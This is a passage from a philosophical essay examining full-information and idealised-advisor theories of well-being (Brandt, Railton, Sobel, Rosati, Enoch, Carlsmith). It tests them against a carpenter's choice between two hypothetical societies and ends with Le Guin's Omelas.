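The ratings also have to be comparable. Pettigrew tries to match the scales that different selves use, but Paul doubts that anyone can do this meaningfully. If people in W just give higher numbers, so that the future carpenter's 90 means what 70 means to him now, his future self would need about 89 per cent of the weight for W to score higher.

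Conditioning could push the result the other way. If a hatchery raised the future rating to 100, W would need only 53 per cent. The carpenter could guard against this by giving less weight to a future self whose values came from conditioning than to one who had found good reasons to change. But he would then have to judge how his values would change before he could set the weights.

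## The fully informed judge

Each of the carpenter's selves knows only part of what matters to his choice, and each judges by the values it has at the time. Many philosophers would rather consult a fully informed version of him. Critics doubt that one mind could know everything relevant about both worlds and still be a version of the carpenter.

### Why improve the judge?

According to the simplest desire theory of well-being, something is good for a person if she wants it. But people often want things because they are misinformed. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, imagines being thirsty and wanting to drink from a glass, then learning that it holds poison. Ignorance can also keep people from wanting things they would enjoy. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tasted it. A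 reader of the proposal for the example society could make either mistake, by wanting free mornings that would bore her or by having no interest in a kind of friendship she would love.

The usual remedy is to ask what she would want if she were well informed. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, gives an alternative that doesn't need a better-informed judge. A man wants a slice of cherry pie, not knowing that he has developed an allergy to cherries. Heathwood says that eating it would be good for him in itself but bad overall, because the illness would frustrate many of his later desires. A simple theory can also cover the pineapple if it counts the liking that the first bite would produce, but then it seems that it must also count the likings that Huxley's hatchery produces.

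If a person's desires determine what is good for her, it is hard to see why anyone should correct them first. David Enoch illustrated the difficulty with a watch. We charge its battery because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, every reading would be right and a flat battery wouldn't matter.

Sobel answers that only desires for the option as it really is should count. In a careful ice-cream tasting, the tasters cleanse their palates between flavours so that each learns how every flavour tastes to her. Nobody has to know in advance which flavour ought to win. This is a good reason to give the carpenter an accurate picture of W, but a weaker reason to put him in an unusually calm or rational state of mind, as some theories also do.

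### From Sidgwick to Railton

Sobel traces the approach back to Mill's competent judges, though later writers mostly consult the person whose good is in question, imagined as better informed. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick considered defining a man's future good as what he would desire now if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him. Heathwood notes that the forecast had to be "emotional as well as intellectual", and that Sidgwick didn't endorse the definition in the end. Under this definition, the carpenter would have to know that he would outlive most of his old friends by a century and also appreciate how that would feel.

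Rawls took up the idea in *A Theory of Justice*. He identified a person's good with the plan of life she would choose after reflecting carefully on the relevant facts and on what it would be like to carry out each plan.

Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) describes a procedure for correcting desires, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at times when they could affect her desires. Nobody praises or blames her or tells her what to value. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this process or result from it. Suppose the carpenter despises unemployed men because his father used to mock an idle neighbour. If he keeps reminding himself that the neighbour was ill, his contempt may fade, and Brandt would then count it as irrational.

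Early training can leave desires that no amount of reflection removes, and Brandt's definition counts them as rational. The lower-caste babies trained to hate books in Huxley's *Brave New World* might still hate them as adults after any number of vivid reminders that books are harmless. Vividness can also mislead. Allan Gibbard pointed out that someone who vividly pictured her companions' digestion might lose her wish to eat with them, even though she had learned no reason not to.

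In 1986 Peter Railton proposed the version that later critics discuss most. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, restates it as a definition, which amounts to this:

X is good for a person if and only if her fully informed self, considering her actual situation, would want her actual self to want X.

Railton describes the informed self as "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances". He also makes no cognitive errors and never lapses in instrumental rationality, the skill of choosing means to one's ends. Railton doesn't require him to be wise or kind. The information can't include the fact that W is the better world for the carpenter, because the informed self would then just repeat it.

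In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and homesick and wants a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, or that milk would upset his stomach further while clear fluids would help. His informed self, Lonnie-Plus, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

### Why ask for advice?

Lonnie-Plus may not be thirsty, so what he wants for himself would be of little use to Lonnie. On the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author illustrate the same problem with someone who wants to see a film. Looking up the start time would be good for her, but her fully informed self already knows it and has no desire to look it up. If only the things her informed self wants for itself were good for her, looking up the time would not be.

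A similar problem arises when a person's informed self has different tastes. James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, says that his informed self might want caviar, but caviar would be wasted on him until he had trained his palate. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving difficult theorems. That self's wish to work on a hard problem hardly bears on what would make the labourer's life go well.

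Railton avoids these problems by asking what the informed self wants for the actual self. The carpenter's informed self already knows what W is like, so he doesn't need a pilot town, but he might well want the carpenter to spend two years in one.

The advisor's own wishes can still distort his advice, because nothing in the definition makes him care about the person he advises. Shemmer gives the example of John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. John's wish doesn't show that cleaning would be good for the neighbour. Similarly, if an informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, we would suspect him of malice before we concluded that hard work was good for anyone.

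Heathwood suggests that the advisor might despise the actual person's poor taste and ignorance, and wish him ill. Theorists could require the advisor to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone. The definition would then be circular, because what is good for the carpenter would be defined as whatever someone who wanted what was good for him would want. Defenders of Railton have to hope that people generally feel some goodwill towards themselves. Usually they do, but they may not feel it towards a very different self.

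### Could one judge know enough?

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind these theories as a bird's-eye view. From there a person could survey all the lives open to her and see each one as she would see it if she were living it. A year earlier, Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had argued that the approach is unworkable. His argument runs roughly as follows:

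1. To compare two lives for a person, a judge must know what each would be like for that person to live.
2. Reports and descriptions can't convey this for every life.
3. So the judge has to live at least some of the lives herself.
4. If she lives them one after another and remembers them, the earlier lives change her experience of the later ones.
5. If she forgets each life before she starts the next, she can experience each as the person would, but she can't compare them until her memories return.
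6. Once they return, she is someone who remembers many lives, and she may judge each life differently from how she judged it while living it.

The second step resembles what Paul later argued about transformative experience. The step seems true of some lives and false of others, but Sobel needs it to be true of only some. If the carpenter faces ten either-or choices, and every combination leads to a different life, he has 1,024 possible lives (2 to the tenth power). A judge who had to live all of them, at 40 years each, would need almost 41,000 years.

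For the fourth step, Sobel uses the example of an Amish person who doesn't know what other options society offers her. A judge who has already been a banker and a concert pianist can't learn what the Amish person's life is like by moving to the farm with her memories intact, because she would know what she was missing or had escaped. The same problem would arise with life in an 18th-century village or a monastery.

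Forgetting solves that problem but creates another. While living on the farm, the judge may find it deeply satisfying to do what her grandparents did, but when she later recalls that life along with a thousand others, she may remember the satisfaction without feeling its force. Sobel also worries that the sudden return of so many memories could drive her mad.

Stipulating that the judge is sane may not solve the problem. As crazy88 and the co-author point out, any judge similar enough to the original person to set the standard for that person's good might go mad. If we keep adding to the carpenter's memory and mental stability until he can cope with all those lives, we may end up consulting somebody else.

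### An advisor who pities us

Even if the judge stays sane, after experiencing perfect knowledge and perfect reasoning she may think the ordinary person so limited that he would be better off dead. Sobel compares this to how we might see our own lives after an accident that caused severe mental damage. We might be unable to judge our remaining life on its merits because we would compare it with the one we had lost. Likewise, the judge's verdict would depend on how far the ordinary life falls below hers rather than on how good it is.

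Healthy people made a similar error when they imagined being on dialysis. Full information should keep a judge from overestimating a patient's misery, since she knows exactly how often he laughs. But she could still find his life pitiful.

The bias matters less when the judge is comparing two lives. A judge who pities the carpenter in both worlds can still say where she pities him less. But people in W live for 200 years, so their lives are closer to hers in length and variety, and she may look down on life in A for that reason alone. An advocate who cited her preference for W would have to show that it didn't come from contempt for short lives.

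### Lives that suit only some people

Rosati's doubts concern the judge's character as well as her memory. Rosati argues that no normal person could fully appreciate two sharply opposed lives. That argument also challenged Mill's real judges, and it applies to religious and secular lives. The meaning a devout woman finds in her evening prayers depends on her belief. A judge who lives that life without ever believing doesn't experience it as the woman does. If the judge does believe, she may be unable to regard the secular life as anything but a loss.

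Shemmer summarizes the objection, which he attributes to both Sobel and Rosati. To decide which way of experiencing an event is best, the judge would need to occupy conflicting points of view at once, but taking up one excludes the others. He thinks this argument succeeds against Railton's view as Railton states it.

Rosati also argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Norlin illustrates this with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them. If the woman has no empathy, she may not care what such an advisor wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie to please an imaginary chocolate-lover. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Robert Noggle describes a similar intuition behind desire theories, that the standards for judging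 a person's life shouldn't be completely alien to her own ends. Whether a person has any reason to obey her advisor is a separate question from whether the advisor could exist, but both questions become harder as the advisor becomes less like her.

Loeb largely agrees with Sobel, but puts more weight on practical limits. According to gwern's summary in *Against utilitarianism*, Loeb argues that learning enough could take lifetimes, and that each new piece of information might change the verdict. Loeb also objects to Brandt's solution, which is to count only what the science of the person's own day can tell her, because it makes her good depend implausibly on when she lives. Under that limit, a Victorian who enjoyed smoking would have had no informed reason to stop, although it was killing him.

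Even if an ideal judge could learn everything at once, Loeb doubts that the judge's motives would have any bearing on the original person's good, because the two would be so different. Murphy quotes a similar remark from Sobel, that the limits the theory removes help to shape "our capacity to value in the ways that we do". For example, a son may treasure an afternoon with his father because there won't be many more of them. A judge with no sense of limited time may know how much he treasures it and still fail to see why.

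### The carpenter's advisor

The example society shows where the procedure fails. Suppose the carpenter is 40 and can either stay in A and die at 80 or move to W and die at 200. For simplicity, assume each world offers him only one life.

1. We give his advisor all the relevant facts about both worlds.
2. The advisor lives in A from the age of 40 to 80, and we erase his memory of those years.
3. He lives in W from the age of 40 to 200.
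4. We restore his memories of A and ask what he wants the carpenter to want.

The first step raises few problems, and the advisor could stop there if the plain facts were bad enough. The next two steps are far-fetched but not obviously incoherent. Even after them, the advisor, like any adult newcomer to W, can't learn what it is like to grow up there.

The procedure gets stuck when the advisor has to compare the two lives. After the carpenter's first 40 years, the advisor remembers another 40 in A and 160 in W, so W accounts for four-fifths of his experience since the lives diverged. Living in W may have led him to value a good conversation more than a well-made staircase. If we reversed the order, he would finish as an old man in A, proud of his staircases, and would remember W from that perspective. Railton's definition doesn't specify which order is correct or which set of values the advisor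 should keep. If he prefers W after one order and A after the other, we still don't have an answer, even though he has all the information about both lives.

Krister Bykvist discusses the reverse of this problem in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. Someone considering marriage knows that he will prefer to be single if he marries and to be married if he stays single, whereas the carpenter would prefer whichever world he lived in. In both cases, knowing how one's preferences would change doesn't settle which preferences to go by.

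An advisor would give the same answer in either order if A were a place of constant famine, and perhaps also if the pleasures of W impressed even a proud old carpenter. So the procedure can produce clear verdicts when one world is much better by the standards of both, but people rarely need an ideal advisor in those cases.

### Settling for less than a perfect judge

Some replies drop the requirement that one judge survey everything. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that the designers of a powerful AI could have the AI work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. As crazy88 and a co-author point out, an AI that used an informed self in this way would need a good estimate of what people value, not a definition of it. They also consider replacing the single judge with a parliament, an idea they take from Bostrom. The parliament's members are versions of one person that developed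 along different paths, and they vote and trade with one another.

No member has to remember more than one life, so the parliament avoids the problems with erasing memories. The carpenter's version from A and his version from W might agree on ten years in W with a right to return. But each still knows only his own life, and the result depends on who gets a seat. One seat for each year of life would favour W, just as equal weights for each year did in Pettigrew's formula. crazy88 and their co-author also concede that it isn't clear that the parliament would prevent its members from despising ordinary lives.

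Gwern would drop the requirement that the judge never makes a mistake. A judge who may be wrong can have incomplete information and remember her lives imperfectly. Gwern also dismisses the fears of madness and contempt, because they depend on an ideal judge reacting as a human would. That is fair if the judge can be any sufficiently powerful mind. But Railton needs the judge to be a version of the person, and a version of the carpenter presumably would react as a human does.

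In the discussion below gwern's essay, a commenter imagines Alice and Bob, who live for a single day. Alice spends it reading a good book, while baboons beat Bob up. Anyone can see that Alice has the better life. Gwern answers that solving easy cases doesn't prove we can solve them all, just as knowing that one simple computer program will stop doesn't give us a way to tell whether any given program will. Both points seem right. We can accept Sobel's argument and still make many ordinary comparisons, but the choice between W and A isn't much like the easy case of Alice and Bob.

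Several graduate theses defend the judge more directly. Stephen Campbell compares lives in pairs and accepts that the ranking will be imprecise. Anton Tupa denies that a judge must take up the viewpoint of a life to assess it, because he doubts that knowing what something is like tells us much about its value. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati's worry that the theory ties a person too closely to her present motives. Beaulieu counts people's ideals about what kind of person to become among those motives. This reply works better for a carpenter who already admires people with many interests than for one whose only ideal is to provide for his family.

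Like Norlin, Murphy thinks a theory with a more modest information requirement might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. He goes further and defends a simple theory that appeals only to what people actually want. On that view, the carpenter's lack of interest in W counts as it is. This avoids the need for an impossible judge, but a defender has to explain cases like the poisoned drink another way, as Heathwood does with the cherry pie. It also gives full weight to desires that people formed because they had few options.

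### Advice a person could accept

Shemmer sets aside whether the advisor could exist and asks what he could reasonably recommend. Suppose I dislike bitter lemonade but am about to drink some, thinking it is gin. My informed self wants me to stop wanting the drink. But if he just wants the desire to vanish, he is hoping for an unexplained change in my mind. If he imagines me with all his information, he is advising a copy of himself, and the caviar problem returns.

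Shemmer therefore thinks the advisor should recommend a desire only if it would be rational for me to adopt it once I learned that the advisor wanted me to have it. The advisor must be able to justify the recommendation to me, or to someone I have good reason to trust. A warning that my glass contains petrol passes this test, because someone could check the glass and I already want to stay alive.

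Advice based only on the advisor's experiences fails the test. If he has tasted vanilla ice cream and I have only had chocolate, he can't justify a preference for vanilla by appealing to anything I already want. He might say vanilla would give me a delight I remember from other things, but nobody can verify that his delight feels like mine. His preferences may also change over time, so they don't provide a stable standard.

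Shemmer sees that this restriction has an unwelcome result. He imagines a man who hates gay people but whose informed self has come to respect them after two weeks on an island with a gay companion. Most of us think the man would be better off if he changed too. But he would think his informed self was mad, and no evidence he accepts would persuade him otherwise. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either the theory or our intuitions about what is good for people.

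Shemmer's standard may be too strict. People often try a dish because a friend with similar tastes recommends it, and few of us think this unreasonable. A person's informed self should be an even better guide, since the two started out with the same tastes. But if Shemmer is right, the carpenter's advisor can tell him about death rates and free hospitals in W, and how these serve goals the carpenter already has, but can't simply tell him that he would come to love a life without wages. The advice would then cover roughly what a careful reader can judge from outside.

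### Informed but not ideal

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends the view that satisfying a person's informed preferences is what makes her life go well. Informed preferences are the ones she is able to form from accurate information and careful judgement. He distinguishes them from actual preferences, which are the ones people happen to have, and from ideal preferences, which are the ones they would have with complete information and unlimited mental abilities. He calls the version of the theory based on ideal preferences "untenable".

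Information and consistency come in degrees, and Fumagalli allows the required amount to vary with the person and the choice. The economist Robert Sugden has objected that such theories assume a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each of us. Fumagalli replies that researchers can identify informed preferences without assuming such an agent exists. One approach, from B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, counts an option as better for someone if she never chooses the alternative when both are available. If her choices vary with how the options are presented, researchers leave the question open unless they can show that she made a mistake, such as picking the more expensive of two identical insurance policies because she misread the price.

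Critics also say that people's preferences conflict too often for anyone to reconstruct the informed ones. Fumagalli answers that people who make a few inconsistent choices usually still have a consistent core of preferences, and that people in experiments are willing to revise such choices when they notice the inconsistency. Even when the way an option is presented affects how much someone would pay for it, researchers can often set upper and lower limits on that amount.

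This is a persuasive defence for insurance or pensions, which people choose often and can learn about. It is less help with W, because nobody in A has ever had to choose between the two worlds, so there is no record of choices from which to extract a consistent core. Bernheim concedes that his method may not be very informative where people's choices are very inconsistent. Someone also has to decide how much information a choice between worlds requires. If it requires knowing what 160 years in W would be like, the theory needs Sobel's impossible judge again. If two years in a pilot town and long talks with returned emigrants are enough, the informed judge is an ordinary person back from a trial, who may misremember his old opinions and still hasn't lived in W past the age of 42.

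## Whether an idealised verdict is unique and binding

Suppose an ideal advisor is possible after all, and the carpenter has one who knows everything relevant about A and W. An advocate of W who cites this advisor must still show that the advisor could reach only one verdict. The same facts might lead an informed version of the carpenter to prefer either world, depending on how he took them in. The advocate must also explain why the carpenter should care what the advisor wants.

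### More than one vivid picture

Brandt asked people to bring the relevant facts to mind as vividly as possible. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objects that there is no single most vivid way to represent a fact. A person can put the same fact into words or into pictures. The two may affect her desires differently, and the fact doesn't determine which she should use.

If the carpenter moves to W at 40, he will have about 58,000 free mornings. He can imagine one of them, in which he planes a board for his own pleasure while a neighbour's child sweeps up the shavings. He can also imagine all of them in a row, most of them after everyone he knew in A has died. Both pictures are accurate, but the first may make him want to go and the second may make him want to stay. Imagining more vividly doesn't help him decide, because he can add detail to either picture.

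Picturing the facts more vividly isn't always an improvement, as with Gibbard's diner who pictures everyone's digestion. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard discusses a civil servant who stays honest partly because he doesn't dwell on what bribes would buy. If he pictured the luxuries vividly enough, he might give in. By Brandt's definition, his wish to stay honest would then be irrational, because it didn't survive a vivid look at the facts. A defender of Brandt could insist that the civil servant also picture the people he would cheat, but would then have to say how vividly he should picture each side, and Velleman's objection would apply again.

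### Two orders, two verdicts

The order in which someone learns things can matter too. Suppose the carpenter cares about company and about doing useful work, and that W is better for company while A is better for useful work. Let c be the share of his concern that goes to company, and score the worlds like this:

V(W) = 10 × c

V(A) = 10 × (1 − c)

He starts with c at 0.5, so the worlds tie. Then he learns two things in vivid detail. One is what it is like to have friends he has known for a century, which moves c halfway to 1. The other is what it is like to build staircases that nobody needs, which moves c halfway to 0.

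| Order | c after the first account | c after the second | V(W) | V(A) | He prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends, then staircases | 0.75 | 0.375 | 3.75 | 6.25 | A |
| Staircases, then friends | 0.25 | 0.625 | 6.25 | 3.75 | W |

He has the same information either way. Brandt would tell him to go over both accounts again, but repetition doesn't settle the matter here. If he keeps alternating between them, c ends up swinging between one-third and two-thirds, and the account he heard last always determines his verdict.

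The numbers are invented, but order does affect real people. Students' answers about their happiness depended much more on their love lives when a question about dating came first. A defender may reply that an ideal judge wouldn't make the error of favouring whatever he heard last. That would be an error if there were a correct value of c to miss. But on a theory that derives the carpenter's good from his informed desires, no value of c is correct until the theorist has said which informed desires count.

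What a person learns first sometimes has the larger effect, because it affects how they interpret everything they learn later. In an example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a man meets a woman who loves the Stoics, moves to another state with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with her libertarian friends. If he had met someone else first, he might have ended up with quite different values. Similarly, if the carpenter gets to know some happily retired people before he reads about closed workshops, he may see the closures as a release. If he reads about the workshops first, he may think the retired people are making the best of a loss. Learning further facts could then make the two versions of him disagree more.

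A theorist needs a rule for choosing the order in which the facts are learned. She can't pick the order that leads to the right verdict, since on her theory the verdict determines which answer is right. She could use the order in which the carpenter would come across the facts, but this might depend on chance events, such as which bus he caught. She could imagine a mind that takes in everything at once, but that mind would still have to represent the facts in some particular way.

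She could also consider every possible order and go with the majority. Ten facts have 3,628,800 orders, which is not a problem in theory. But the majority depends on how she divides up the facts. Suppose she splits the account of friendship into nine chapters, each of which moves c halfway to 1, and leaves the account of the staircases as one chapter. Nine orders in ten will then end with a chapter on friendship and favour W.

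### When informed selves disagree

Defenders of idealisation can accept some disagreement among the informed versions of a person. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* argues that a theory shouldn't be more precise than its subject, just as a definition of baldness shouldn't make a single hair decisive. If those versions recommend different lives, the commenter would call the lives incomparable.

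A small improvement to one of two incomparable lives doesn't make it the better life, as it would if the two were equally good. Suppose the carpenter's informed selves include every value of c from one-third to two-thirds. They would then all prefer W only if an improvement added more than 3.3 points to its score. A fine workshop worth one point would leave them divided.

The idealised verdict can still rule out some choices. Carlsmith points out that hardly any of his possible informed selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he did. These selves might agree about much more, but he notes that followers of Hume have little reason to expect it. Humeans hold that the facts we already know can't determine what to want for its own sake, so it is unclear why knowing the rest would.

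If the carpenter's informed selves are divided, neither an advocate nor a critic of W can tell him whether he would endorse it if he knew more. At most, each can say that some well-informed versions of him would agree with them.

### Enoch's challenge

Even a unanimous verdict may not have any authority. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, builds the comparison with a watch into a general argument against informed-desire theories. It runs roughly as follows:

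1. We normally have reason to improve the conditions of a judgement because this makes the judgement more likely to match a fact that doesn't depend on it.
2. On an informed-desire theory, W is good for the carpenter because he would want it under ideal conditions. There is no independent fact about whether W is good for him.
3. So the theorist can't justify ideal conditions in the normal way.
4. The other justifications are either ad hoc or assume independent facts about value after all.
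5. So the theorist has no good reason to idealise.

The first premise fits ordinary cases. To find out which of two people is taller, we look at them up close and on level ground, because one of them is taller whatever we think. The fourth premise needs more argument. A theorist might say that informed desires give better answers than actual ones, since a thirsty man who knew his drink was poisoned wouldn't want it. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument but thinks it isn't enough, because people could devise any number of theories to fit the answers they already want.

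A theorist might also appeal to ordinary practice, since, as Lewis observed, we try to imagine something more fully when we are unsure whether it is good. Enoch thinks we do this because most of us believe, at least implicitly, that there are independent facts about value, and think imagining something fully is a good way to discover them. This belief may be false, but it explains the practice better than the informed-desire theory does.

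He allows one exception, for a theorist who admits that her account revises the ordinary idea of value and offers informed desire as the best available replacement. Sobel observes that several prominent defenders, including Brandt, Lewis and Railton, presented their theories this way, so the objection affects fewer of them than it first seems to. But if an advocate of W offers informed desire as a replacement for what the carpenter means by "good", the carpenter can ask why he should adopt it, especially if it would commit him to a world he dislikes.

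### Wanting W as it is

Sobel replies to the third and fourth premises that only desires for the option as it really is should count. An informed-desire theorist believes there is an independent fact about what living in W would be like, even though she doesn't believe there is one about whether W is good for the carpenter. Sobel adds that she would look arbitrary if she preferred the less accurate desires instead.

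He also thinks Enoch is wrong to treat actual desires as the natural starting point. Enoch argues that a person's good has to connect with her as she actually is, or it will be alien to her. But people are sometimes alienated from desires they actually have, such as a craving they would like to lose. They also often welcome guidance based on desires they don't have yet. Travellers ask local people where to eat, and parents tell children "try it, you might like it", and nobody finds these suggestions threatening.

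This reply justifies correcting the carpenter's mistakes about W, but it doesn't help when two accurate pictures move him in different directions. If he wants W after imagining one free morning and rejects it after imagining all 58,000, both reactions are to W as it would actually be. So the reason for consulting an informed judge doesn't settle which one to consult.

Leaving out facts that nobody experiences helps with some of Gibbard's cases. It excludes the digestion, for example, because nobody at the table experiences it. But the same rule would exclude the fact that life in the experience machine is simulated, and most people in the surveys gave that fact some weight. In the civil servant's case, a perfect forecast might well include the pleasures of a bribe. Sobel is defending a theory of well-being, so he can say that the money would be good for the man without saying that he ought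 to take it.

The comparison with restaurants is weakest where W is most unusual. A traveller who takes a local's advice expects to enjoy her dinner as the person she already is. The carpenter may have to lose his pride in earning a living before he can enjoy W, and he may regard that loss as harm.

In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch again objects that these theorists usually privilege some of our actual responses rather than letting all of them determine what is good.

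### An advisor who keeps our desires

The advisor's recommendations might have more authority if he weren't allowed to change a person's basic desires. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, defends an advisor of this kind as an account of people's reasons for action. She distinguishes motivated desires, which rationally depend on other desires, from unmotivated ones, which don't. Someone may want to take the number 5 bus because she wants to spend the day at the beach. If the bus doesn't go there, the advisor can disregard her wish to take it. But if she simply woke up wanting to be at the beach, the advisor treats that desire as part of her circumstances, along with her abilities.

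Like Railton's advisor, this advisor must fit the advice to the actual person, including her lack of self-control. In an example Tubert takes from the philosophers Gary Watson and Michael Smith, a squash player is so angry after a humiliating defeat that she would hit her opponent if she went over to shake hands. Her advisor therefore wants her to leave the court and calm down.

The carpenter might want to keep his trade as a means to something else or for its own sake. If he wants it only to feed his family, and W would feed them anyway, his advisor can set the desire aside. If he loves the work itself, making staircases that people need, the advisor has to respect that. The carpenter has little reason to object that such advice comes from a stranger, because it starts from what he cares about now.

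This would also remove the order effect from the example above, provided that the carpenter's concerns for company and useful work are both unmotivated and the advisor must leave their strengths unchanged. The value of c would then stay at 0.5 whatever the advisor learned, but the two worlds would tie and the carpenter would be no closer to a decision. Keeping people's basic desires fixed also protects bad ones, such as the hatred of books in Huxley's lower castes, a problem that Brandt faced too.

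### Choosing the procedure

Carlsmith once took a theory of this general kind, which he calls idealising subjectivism, as his best guess about value. He came to doubt it because of problems with circularity, indeterminacy and what he calls passivity.

The circularity appears when we ask how to idealise someone. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that reading a certain novel would turn her into an egoist. The book contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Whether egoism or altruism is right for her depends on whether her ideal self has read it, and the ordinary facts don't determine which version of her is ideal.

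Asking the altruist which way of reflecting she favours now may not settle which one to use, because she may be torn about that too. If her preference did decide the matter, it would overrule everything else she cares about, and nothing could show that it was mistaken. In practice people don't treat such preferences as final. If the altruist learned that her favourite way of reflecting would make her stop caring about her friends, she might reasonably give it up.

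Asking instead which procedure she would favour once she was ideal is circular, because we would already have to know which procedure makes her ideal. It is like choosing a voting system by a vote under the best voting system. Accepting any procedure that people would endorse after going through it is too permissive. The egoist would be glad she had read the novel, and a skilled brainwasher could make his victims grateful for the brainwashing.

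Besides order effects, another source of the indeterminacy is that idealisation has no obvious stopping point. A theorist might define a person's good as what ten copies of her would want after a thousand years of thought, with ten more copies checking each step. Carlsmith asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. Any limit seems to leave room for mistakes that a longer process would catch. Longer processes also produce stranger results. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light reflected between tiny machines. When Carlsmith says he would prefer happy puppies playing on the grass, this version replies that this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

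He uses "passivity" to mean treating every choice as an attempt to match someone else's answer. Suppose a person ought to do whatever she would do with full information, and she finally gets full information. She is trying to do what she ought to do, and the theory implies that this is whatever she would do in her current situation. She can't get an answer by consulting her ideal self, because she is that self, so at some point she has to choose.

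Carlsmith concludes that people must partly decide which of their hypothetical selves to heed, and that this decision helps to create their values. One of his friends was distressed that his own ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books. Carlsmith replies that the friend doesn't have to accept such a self as an authority. He can respond to the fact that he would become Voldemort under certain conditions as he would to any other fact. Idealised selves can still be useful advisors. Carlsmith often imagines a ghost version of himself who can travel anywhere in space and time, and he trusts this ghost partly because it isn't much cleverer than he is.

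If Carlsmith is right that we can choose which informed self to heed, the carpenter can accept that his informed self would endorse W and still decline to go. This seems sensible when the informed self has been through a thousand lives and a change of character. But the same freedom would let people dismiss advice they need. Shemmer's bigot, whose informed self has come to respect gay people, could choose to ignore that self too. Carlsmith admits that he has no full account of what makes such a choice more than arbitrary. A defender of idealisation can fairly reply that the informed judge was meant to remove this arbitrariness.

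Another reply to Carlsmith is to idealise in small steps, each approved by the self before it. An exhausted carpenter can trust the version of himself who has slept, and that version can trust one who has had a year to read and talk. Neither needs to know in advance what the final procedure should be. This is good practical advice, and Carlsmith agrees that we should often defer to the people we could become this way. It works best at the beginning, when the defects are obvious. Once the carpenter has slept, read and talked, he still has to decide whether to become someone who cares more about company or more about useful work, and different next steps would lead him to different answers.

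### If there is a fact to find

A substantive moral realist, in Korsgaard's sense, thinks that W is good or bad independently of anyone's approval, including an ideal judge's. She can accept Enoch's first premise and justify idealising, because there is an independent fact for the ideal judge to track. On her view, at least one of the carpenter's two verdicts is wrong, unless the worlds are equally good or can't be ranked, and she will want to know which order is more reliable.

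One could look for methods of reflection that work where people can check the answers, as in mathematics and physics, and apply them to value. Carlsmith asks why a subjectivist should accept this proposal if there is no independent truth about value to get right. The realist has a better reply, but she still has to assume that facts about value are similar enough to those of physics. For example, scientists may favour simple theories because the truth in their field is often simple, and the truth about how to live might not be.

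The realist also has to be careful about counting verdicts. Suppose she lets the carpenter's advisor reflect 100 times, in orders chosen at random, and each run has a 60 per cent chance of reaching the truth. He prefers W in 70 runs and A in 30. If the runs were independent, the odds in favour of W would be multiplied by:

(0.6 ÷ 0.4)^(70 − 30) ≈ 11 million

This figure is unreliable because all 100 runs start from the same man. If his upbringing gave him a mistaken view of work, that mistake may affect every run. The realist would learn more from a few advisors with very different histories.

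She treats the advisor's verdict as evidence at most, and the carpenter may set it aside if he has better evidence. If his advisor came to love W but the children there were plainly neglected, she could conclude that the advisor had overlooked something or stopped caring about it.

Realism has its own difficulty. Carlsmith asks why anyone's beliefs about value, even after long reflection, should match facts that exist apart from human desires and have no effect on the world. Some realists answer that mathematics raises the same puzzle, yet people trust it. But mathematicians usually agree about a proof eventually, while the carpenter's informed selves may never agree about W. If people's first values come from evolution and upbringing, those values may never have matched the facts about value, and reflecting under better conditions may not correct them.

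## From one person's approval to a world for everyone

If the carpenter gets past all these problems and endorses a life in W, the example society, he has still judged only one life. To endorse W itself, he would also have to approve of how it treats everyone else in it. Suppose W fills the jobs nobody wants by conscripting a tenth of its people for life to clean sewers and empty bedpans. A resident who escaped the draft may love her free mornings and still think the draft is wrong. Conversely, the carpenter might vote for W for his grandchildren's sake even though he would hate living there.

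### The city and the child

Ursula K. Le Guin's short story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973) describes a prosperous and happy city during its summer festival. A child sits alone in a dark basement, hungry and frightened. The city's prosperity and happiness depend on the child's misery and would end if anyone brought the child out and comforted it. The citizens learn this when they are young. Most are horrified but accept it in time, partly by telling themselves that the child is now too damaged to enjoy freedom. A few go to see the child and then leave the city for good.

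The people who leave Omelas haven't misjudged their own lives, and another happy year there wouldn't change their minds. Like many people who refuse the experience machine, they care about more than how their lives feel. Nearly everyone in Omelas could truthfully tell an interviewer that they are glad to live there, so she would have to ask separately whether they think the arrangement is right.

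People in A also live comfortably while others suffer, often in ways the comfortable could prevent. This may be a good criticism of A, but it doesn't make Omelas acceptable. Leaving Omelas doesn't help the child.

A visitor to the festival would probably have a wonderful time and recommend the city to her friends. Her report would be accurate, but it would cover only the position of a guest. Even a careful visitor can miss the people who fare worst. If she stays with five residents of W chosen at random, the chance that none of them is a conscript is:

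0.9^5 ≈ 59%

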